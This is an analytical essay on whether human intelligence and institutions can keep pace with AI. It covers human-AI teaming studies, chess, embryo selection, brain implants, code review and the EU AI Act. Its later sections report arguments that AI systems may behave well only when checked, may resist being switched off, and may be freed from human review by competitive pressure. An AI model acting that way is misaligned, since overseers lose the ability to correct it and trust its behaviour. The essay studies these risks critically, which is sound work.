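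*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes earlier proofs that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining human and machine answers uses only each side's overall accuracy. Someone has to know which cases each side tends to get right, and even this won't help if both get the same cases wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies this risk in research, where people and AI may rely on the same literature, data and assumptions.

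Most of the early experiments used simple classifiers, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, so we may learn little from them about working with today's models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By late October they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

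So newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. But few of the studies can be used to measure synergy. The shortfall is estimated from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because researchers left the AI-alone condition out of more than nine in ten comparisons. Those comparisons may help an employer decide whether to buy AI for its staff, but they cannot show whether the staff add anything to what the AI does alone.

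The new results also make the hopeful part of the 2024 study less certain. Where people outperformed the AI, Vaccaro and colleagues no longer found a large advantage from adding AI. Results were better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of the work. But these subgroup comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments varied enormously. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

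People with access to an AI tool can still perform far worse than the tool does alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent for physicians without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

These experiments set the task in advance and score the result on a fixed scale, so they don't measure how well people decide what is worth doing. The 2024 study also left out tasks that people and AI can do only together. These omissions matter for AI research, where OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. People may contribute a lot to such work, even if they add nothing to a diagnosis, but that contribution is much harder to measure.

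### How chess teams lost their advantage

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, former world chess champion Garry Kasparov recalls playing 32 computers at once in 1985, when he could beat them all. *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (Juul, 2010) quotes his view that matches between people and computers were interesting only from 1994 to 2004. Computers were too weak before then and too strong afterwards.

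In "freestyle" chess, a team may use any help it likes, including several chess programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament in 2005 with three computers. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their grandmaster opponents were about 1,000 points stronger, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The blog Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs beat stronger players and stronger hardware because they had a better process for getting their computers to look deeply into a position.

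People often cited this story to argue that humans would always have a place beside machines, but the advantage was already shrinking. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, noted that the tournament took place two years before Rybka, a much stronger program, came to dominate computer chess. He expected further improvement to come mainly from the machines rather than people.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan later compared freestyle games with games between computers from 2005 to 2008, using a newer program to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the newer program's choices. The teams did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked performances by average error size. However, the results that put the computers ahead came from matches with longer thinking times, so the comparison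 is not quite fair to the teams.

Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), by the economist Tyler Cowen, describes how human partners told a chess program which lines to ignore and when to stop searching, and set traps in the opening. They also noticed where two programs disagreed and had them analyse the position again. Most of this gets harder as the programs improve. Comparing programs can still help, but people often have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement, and they struggle to judge which program to trust when neither has an obvious weakness. By 2013 some players believed that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still helped in correspondence chess, where a player can take a day over a move.

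Correspondence chess has become very hard to win. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by the player Jon Edwards, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd in 2022. A forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, reports that nobody in that final except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games. A person who could add much to a program's play should win more often than that. But the draws don't prove that people contributed nothing, because all the leading players use similar programs and good play may lead to a draw.

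At tournament speed, people could still improve on a chess computer's play in 2008, but in 2013 they were perhaps adding nothing. That was less than ten years after computers had clearly overtaken the best players. Other work may not follow the same timetable, because the result of a research agenda, unlike that of a chess game, can be disputed. The safer conclusion is that a real human advantage in working with AI may be temporary.

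### What people lose by relying on AI

People who rely on a tool may also get worse at working without it. This hardly matters for long division, but it matters a good deal if the tool can fail or somebody has to notice when it is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the following three months in which it was off. It excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors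 time to get used to it.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, when working without it. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for age and sex made little difference. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

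The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations nearly doubled, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. The fall was largest in the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, where some decline was likely by chance alone. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

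Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. It seems unlikely that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience forgot in three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have looked less carefully because they had come to expect help. Budzyń and colleagues offer this as one explanation, citing an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. Although a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, carelessness should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

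If the effect is real, it also complicates the evidence that AI helps. Randomised trials usually compare colonoscopies with AI against colonoscopies without it, sometimes by doctors who regularly use AI. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI arrived. Afterwards they found them in 25.3 per cent with the AI on and 22.4 per cent with it off. Comparing only the last two figures makes the AI look helpful, even though detection with it was no better than before it arrived. Any measure of how much AI helps people can mislead in this way, because the gap between people with AI and people without it also widens when those without it get worse.

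## Whether human intelligence could be raised in time

Learning, culture and tools leave the brain roughly as evolution made it. Hawking talked about changing the brain in an interview published by the German magazine Focus in September 2001, and several newspapers reported that he wanted people to modify their DNA to stay ahead of computers. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) called this unrealistic. He wrote that changing genes through births would be "absurdly slow" because machines would pass human intelligence before the first engineered generation grew up.

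Hawking had said much the same. Nine days later, *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001) published his original words, which had changed in translation into German and back. He had called genetic engineering slow because of the 18-year wait for results. He thought people "urgently" needed a direct connection between brains and computers, and he repeated this a month later in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001).

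Kurzweil supported brain-computer links and expected microscopic robots to provide them by communicating wirelessly with nerve cells. But he thought even these would let people keep pace only until about the middle of this century. After that, he expected nearly all of a combined mind to be machine and the biological part to hardly matter. He also dismissed gene therapy for adults because he thought any brain built from DNA would remain slow. Part of his case rested on the speed of electronic circuits, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought, but his objection about births depends only on timing.

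### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the one genetic method that parents can already buy. Hormones ripen several of the woman's eggs at once, a doctor collects them, and a laboratory fertilises them. After a few days, technicians read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, calculate its polygenic score, and rank the embryos. The doctor transfers the top-ranked embryo first and tries the next if the pregnancy fails. Nobody alters any DNA, so the parents get a child they could have had by chance.

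The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = i(n) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among the embryos. The factor i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and only 2.51 for a hundred.

The best-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ come from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points and simulated 10 million couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points.

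Their σ is what a perfect predictor would give if the added-up effects of genes accounted for half the variation in IQ. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so its variance is 225. Half of that is 112.5, and siblings differ from one another by only half the genetic variance, or 56.25, whose square root is 7.5. Real scores are far from perfect. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 4.9 per cent as the share of variation in IQ that a score from 2022 could explain. He takes 14 per cent, from a large study of siblings, as the most that any score of this type could reach. The same formula then gives much smaller gains:

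| Embryos | Shulman and Bostrom's σ of 7.5 | Score explaining 14% | Score explaining 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

Medical Xpress (2019) reported a gain of 2.5 points with five embryos, from a separate set of simulations, which is close to the last column. For comparison, Gusev notes that one person's score differs by 8 points on average between two tests taken a month apart. (That difference is noise, which averages out over many people, whereas a genetic gain does not.)

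Companies claim larger gains. In *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander described an IQ predictor that the company Herasight had launched and said was worth 6 to 9 extra points. A competitor, Nucleus, was already predicting IQ from embryo data that parents forwarded from another firm, and Herasight attacked Nucleus's predictions as misleading and unreliable. With ten embryos, a gain of 6 points requires a score that explains about 14 per cent of the variation, which is Gusev's ceiling, and a gain of 9 points requires about 30 per cent.

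Whether 30 per cent is possible depends on which estimate of the upper limit is right. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) put the limit at 33 per cent or more, using studies of unrelated people. But in such studies, the advantages of a good home can look like the effects of genes. Embryos from the same parents would grow up in the same home, so the sibling figure is the better guide for choosing between them. That figure may still be somewhat low, since poor IQ tests hide part of any genetic effect. Companies can check their scores on adult siblings, but nobody will know for decades how selected children do as adults.

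Parents will usually gain less than the table suggests. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When Branwen modelled these losses for two real groups of patients, the theoretical gain of about 3 IQ points from the best score available in 2016 fell to 0.4 points in one group and 0.7 in the other. The scores also work mainly for people of European descent, as Medical Xpress reports. Many parents have other priorities too, and in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight explains why most do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

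A small rise in average IQ can have a larger effect at the extremes. If a group's average rose by 6 points, people with an IQ above 145 would be about three times as common in it, and a few exceptional researchers may matter more than a slightly brighter population. But uptake limits this too, as Branwen doubts that more than a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF to select embryos. If each child selected this way gained 3.6 points, the national average would rise by about a third of a point per generation, compared with 7.5 points or more from the Flynn effect at its height.

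### Stronger genetic methods

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection, and doctors cannot safely collect many more. Laboratories may eventually make eggs from stem cells, which can turn into other types of cell, so that couples could choose among hundreds of embryos. But the table shows that going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain.

*Iterated embryo selection* gets around this by repeating the selection before anyone is born. Shulman and Bostrom describe a cycle of four steps:

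1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, in six months or less.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to a large one.

Ten rounds would take about five years. If each round used ten embryos and worked as well as the first, the total gain would be 115 points with a perfect score and 36 with the 2022 score. Real gains would be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs.

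The main obstacle is the second step, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry. Most of the progress Branwen describes was in mice and rats. He estimated that the method was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million, and he thought it might never be used clinically. To avoid inbreeding, laboratories would also need either to use many donors or to devote much of the selection to removing harmful genes. With many donors, the children would be less closely related to the people raising them, which may deter parents.

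Embryo editing rewrites DNA directly, with tools such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, and Branwen found that editing could not handle more than a few changes at once. Each cut might also damage DNA elsewhere.

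Editing embryos also requires more knowledge than selecting them. A variant can predict high scores only because people tend to inherit it together with another variant that raises them. The first variant is still good enough for ranking embryos, but editing it would achieve nothing. Writing whole chromosomes from scratch would avoid the limit on the number of edits, and Branwen thought that existing polygenic scores were good enough to guide it. He estimated that writing a full human genome would cost about $1 billion.

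Gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors already use it against some diseases caused by a single faulty gene. To raise intelligence, it would probably have to change many genes in a large share of the brain's cells. The skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier all make delivery difficult. Adult brains are also much less flexible than children's, so a gene that helps a brain grow may do little in an adult.

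Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for stronger genetic methods, adds in *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) that treatments to raise adult intelligence are hard to test. Geneticists can learn which variants go with high intelligence from the billions of people already alive, but trying a treatment on one adult takes perhaps a year and yields a single data point. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but little about whether it makes people more intelligent. He expects adult methods to take decades unless somebody funds them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

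### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface picks up electrical signals from nerve cells, and software translates them into cursor movements or words. The published trials have involved very few people. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, had given implants to 12 people by September 2025.

Brain implants have changed some patients' lives by restoring communication or control lost to illness or injury. In 2023 a team at Stanford University enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute by attempting to speak. That is about 5 bits a second, half the rate of a fast typist. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first user had reached 8 bits a second with a cursor. The tasks differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but both are below what a healthy person manages with a keyboard. Neither result shows that an implant can make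 anyone reason better or learn faster.

More electrodes would probably raise these rates, though how fast a healthy user makes decisions may still limit them. Getting knowledge into the brain is harder than getting signals out. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that screens already send information from the internet into the brain through the eyes, which take it in very well. An implant would beat reading only if it could write a skill or a belief directly into the brain in the form the brain uses, which scientists are a long way from knowing. Nick Bostrom, who wrote the embryo selection paper with Shulman, reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to the book, lists the health risks of surgery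 among his reasons for doubting that implants would lead to superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that progress here could advance AI instead. If scientists began to work out how brains store knowledge, AI researchers might use half-understood results before doctors could turn them into a working implant.

### Safety, fairness and consent

The safety risks depend on the method. Embryo selection creates no new mutations. However, a variant that raises one trait may worsen another, and an embryo that ranks high for intelligence may rank low for health. Iterated selection could produce combinations of genes that no living person has. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay objected that geneticists have measured small effects one at a time and cannot assume that thousands of them will add up harmlessly. Side effects could take decades to show. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing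 any trait too far is dangerous and expects people to stop after a few standard deviations, but that is still 30 IQ points or more, well outside the range in which anyone has tested the genetic predictions.

Fairness is a problem even if the methods are safe. Branwen thought that if IVF patients could choose among hundreds of embryos, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions. The benefits would go mostly to families of European descent unless geneticists improved the scores for everyone else. Benson-Tilsen wants to fund that research and to make the methods cheap. But if they were cheap, parents might feel obliged to use them once their neighbours did.

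The history of eugenics makes many people suspicious of the idea. In the early twentieth century, governments that believed they could breed better citizens sterilised people by force. Benson-Tilsen answers that he wants parents to decide for their own children. That answers the charge of coercion as long as governments stay out of the decision, which he cannot guarantee. Older surveys cited in the encyclopedia entry *Iterated embryo selection* found that only 13 to 28 per cent of respondents approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. Approval may rise with familiarity, as it did for IVF after the first birth in 1978.

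Embryos cannot consent to selection or editing, whereas an adult can consent to a brain implant. This objection to selection is weaker than it looks, because the selected child would never have existed if the parents had chosen a different embryo. Editing changes an embryo that might have become a healthy child anyway, so a mistake harms someone who could have been better off. A plan to raise clever children to protect the world from AI adds another burden, because other people will have chosen the children's life's work before they are born, and the children may well prefer to do something else.

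### When the first enhanced researchers would start work

If the first children are born a year after a method is ready, they will turn 18 after 19 years and start independent research after about 26 years, at about age 25. Exceptional people start earlier, but a plan that relies on teenagers doing decisive research is a poor one.

Benson-Tilsen compares this with the arrival of advanced AI by using a constant yearly chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will appear. He defines AGI as AI that can reason generally and improve itself, and could probably take over the world soon after its creation. The median arrival is less than 14 years away at 5 per cent a year, and less than seven at 10 per cent, which he considers extremely aggressive. The last two columns apply these rates from the end of 2026.

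| Method ready | Children turn 18 | Research begins | No AGI yet, at 5% a year | No AGI yet, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2045 | 2052 | 26% | 6% |
| 2036 | 2055 | 2062 | 16% | 2% |
| 2046 | 2065 | 2072 | 9% | 1% |

Only ordinary embryo selection belongs in the first row, and it adds a few IQ points at best. The methods that might produce large gains belong in the second row or below. On the shortest forecasts, the children would be far too young to help. Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, when even children from embryos chosen today would be newborns.

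Benson-Tilsen concedes that his preferred methods are "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone can be confident it will. He thinks today's AI gets most of its ability by copying skills that people have already written down, so its rapid progress does not show that developers have found what general intelligence requires. He also expects AI to speed up coding much more than work on the most important research ideas. METR's finding that AI has probably accelerated progress at Anthropic is some evidence against this, although METR measured progress mainly on tasks with checkable answers, where his explanation would predict gains. His doubts justify keeping some probability on later dates, but they give no reason to expect a delay of 26 years.

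### Whether to fund it anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares give a flat "No" to the question of whether enhancement can let people keep pace with AI. They compare enhancement to trying to build a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T, Ford's first mass-market car. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but engineers would have had good cars long before they could build one. The analogy only illustrates their view, but the timetable and the ease of copying a trained model both support it.

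Yet they want people to augment human intelligence. They hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger, even without matching a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen shares this hope. He thinks making AI safe is an extremely hard intellectual problem, held back more by a lack of insight than by a lack of money. Enhanced researchers might solve it, or find a way to do without AGI.

He also argues that the work is worth funding even when AGI will probably come first. Suppose more funding would let enhanced people end the danger in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AGI would otherwise arrive in that decade. At 5 per cent a year, this is

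0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

or five percentage points less risk of extinction. Even at 10 per cent a year, it is about one point. Few people work on human enhancement, so he thinks one more could make an unusually large difference. He asks whether a reader would prefer to be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on this.

The subtraction is correct, but the benefit is smaller than it looks. The calculation assumes that enhanced people would certainly end the danger once they arrived. If they had a one-in-ten chance of ending it, the benefit would fall from five points to half a point. The calculation also assumes that AGI would certainly be fatal without them, and that funding could bring their arrival forward by ten years, although the time a child needs to grow up cannot be shortened. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that he has collected arguments for one side and left out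 the ways enhancement could increase the danger. One obvious risk is that some of the cleverest people might work for AI developers and speed them up.

Cutting the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would still be worth a lot of money. So even after these corrections, there is a case for some funding, at least for anyone who thinks the risk is real and the methods can be made safe. But the funding would be a long-term bet, and it wouldn't help people who have to deal with AI in the next ten years.

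Raising human intelligence would help most if somebody slows AI down. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause should give people time to become capable of handling the problem. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as making the pause a year longer. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise don't think augmentation can replace a halt to AI research. But enhancement would require a pause of decades. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing AI development would end before a child from an embryo selected today started school.

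## Whether people can govern systems they cannot match

Slow human development is dangerous only if people must match AI to control it, and many AI researchers assume they must. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who saw "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. The AI researcher Stuart Russell compares humanity's possible future to the position of gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, a more intelligent species.

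But gorillas did not build humans, test them or decide which ones to keep. And among humans, the less capable party often governs the more capable one.

### Parliaments, shareholders and patients

An elected parliament could not defeat its own army, and few of its members could plan a battle. It governs the army through budgets and laws, which work only while soldiers obey. This arrangement sometimes fails, as in Myanmar in 2021, when the army overthrew the elected government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits how much a government can harm the population they come from. AI weapons would remove this safeguard because they have no ties to the population. A parliament could still stop paying for chips and electricity, as long as people still controlled the payments.

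Most shareholders could not run the company they own, but they elect its board, and the law makes managers publish accounts checked by an outside auditor. Managers also want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison. But Enron's managers still hid huge debts from shareholders until 2001, and its auditor approved the accounts. Auditing carries over to AI fairly well, since an auditor can check work without being able to do it. The threat of prison does not, but people have powers over an AI that no shareholder has over a manager. They can test it in thousands of invented situations, retrain it or delete it, though these powers help only if somebody notices that something is wrong.

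Patients often can't judge a diagnosis, but they can refuse treatment or ask another doctor. Licensing boards and courts deal with some bad doctors, and most doctors want their patients to recover. One AI can likewise check another, though two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Establishing that an AI's goals include its users' well-being is much harder.

In all three cases the expert's advantage is narrow. A surgeon is better than the patient at surgery, but probably no better at persuading a judge or hiding money. Today's AI is also much better at some things than others, so the comparisons fit it reasonably well. A superintelligence would also be better at finding the weak points in any arrangement people had made, so the comparisons fit it badly. The cases show that people can fall behind in ability without losing control, but not that this holds however large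 the gap becomes.

They also depend on somebody having the time to check.

### Human review as the slow step

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

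| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active programmer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per programmer rose 2.09-fold, although He and colleagues attribute only a 1.46-fold gain to AI on their more cautious estimate. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed more code than before but a smaller share of the total, and on these figures the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

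Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps human review had never caught much, since even before the target, reviewers approved more than half of the human-reviewed changes without comment. Or the harm may take longer to appear. The study could not measure outages or how hard the code would be to maintain, and it covered only one company, unusually keen on AI.

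The AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure how much of the thinking AI does. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can approve something without understanding it. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

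Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination as a remedy. An independent auditor would pick an important piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to stop work that depends on it until they could. The auditors would not expect anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that lets work continue only if the people responsible understand what it builds on.

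Sampling would let a few auditors cover a lot of work. If staff failed to understand one contribution in ten, auditors who checked 20 at random would find at least one such case 88 per cent of the time. If staff failed to understand only one in a thousand, that chance would fall to 2 per cent. Auditors could therefore detect a general decline in understanding, but they would probably miss a single dangerous flaw unless they knew where to look.

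### The pacing problem in law

Legal scholars call the tendency of technology to change faster than the law the *pacing problem*. Amodei uses "pacing" differently, to mean slowing AI down, which is one possible response to the problem. In a small example of the problem, American bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on how banks should check the mathematical models they rely on, but left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 revision because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted by Bodkin and colleagues.

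The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI as a whole. It imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
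| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

An amending law of July 2026 set the new dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most duties for high-risk systems will now take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The original draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, which suited a program for screening job applicants but not a chatbot with many possible uses. Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT was released.

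The postponement alone adds 16 months. In that time METR's time horizon would grow 5.6-fold on its trend since 2019, or 22-fold on the latest reading. But the speed of AI does not explain the whole delay. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and businesses complained about the cost. Lawmakers can act quickly when they agree on what to forbid. The same amending law prohibits AI practices that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate content without the consent of the person shown, and that ban applies from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law entered into force.

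Lawmakers also don't have to update a law for every new model. Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. That duty makes as much sense for a model from 2028 as for one from 2021, although Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how much understanding it requires. A rule written in general terms can last, but enforcing it still takes reviewers, who are in short supply.

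### A century of change in a decade

The gap could become much wider. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as a year earlier. Together, these give 25-fold annual growth in AI's research effort, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort. Once AI's research effort matched that of humans, AI would soon account for most of the total, and research would speed up greatly.

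If technology advanced ten times as fast, institutions would not speed up to match. A law that took as long as the AI Act would have to deal with about 66 years of change at the old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century with everyone awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed. It would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

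One objection is that slow institutions would hold technology back as well. A new drug reaches patients only after trials and a regulator's approval, however quickly an AI designs it. If people held up every new technology in this way, technology could not get far ahead of them. Institutions can also speed up, as when regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less where experiments are slow or expensive.

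The objection applies where a new technology needs permission, a factory or a clinical trial. It applies poorly to software, which a company can release within hours, and to weapons that a government develops in secret. It also assumes that people will wait for approval they could avoid, but the software company that He and colleagues studied kept its output rising by letting more of its code bypass human review.

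### How competition removes people from decisions

Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. A firm that waits for approval needs 70 minutes, or about 1.2 times as long as a rival that does not. If the AI's time falls to 6 minutes, the firm that waits takes 2.7 times as long as its rival. At 36 seconds, it takes almost 18 times as long. Approval takes 10 minutes in every case, but the relative delay grows as the AI gets faster. Approval may also make decisions worse, because when an AI is better than people at a task, people working with it often do worse than the AI alone.

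How much this matters depends on how important speed is to the task. A ten-minute delay can be disastrous in share trading or air defence, but few patients choose one surgeon over another for reaching a decision ten minutes sooner.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes how a firm might stop checking an AI's work. At first people review it carefully. After months without a correction, the reviews look like a waste of money, and the firm drops them. It then gives the AI broader goals, followed by access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse to do this lose business to competitors that do.

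Hendrycks goes further and argues that natural selection will shape the AI systems themselves. Selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions. He expects the winners to be "selfish", meaning they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An AI told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to earn less. AI systems that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

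The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development is closer to breeding dogs than to evolution in the wild. People choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. Engineers also plan large changes and copy ideas from one another, whereas natural selection mostly works through small, blind variations passed from parent to offspring. Even fierce competition between breeders can produce docile animals. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

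Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. In his later essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers critics who say that developers will have to judge AI by its behaviour because they won't understand how it works inside. He points out that dog breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But owners soon notice a dog that bites, while an AI may behave well only when somebody is checking. If firms check less, they will be worse at selecting for obedience. Boudry and Friederich have good reason to doubt that AI will inevitably become selfish, but their comparison with breeding depends on human attention, which competition discourages.

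People could lose influence even if every AI did what it was told. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and most governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If AI does that work, economies and governments have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can be less responsive to them. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help people buy what they need, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Scientific American's advice that humans should try to stay economically relevant follows from similar reasoning.

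Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. He finds that they describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none that would slow it. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, perhaps well before the most capable systems arrive. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people may decline to walk through.

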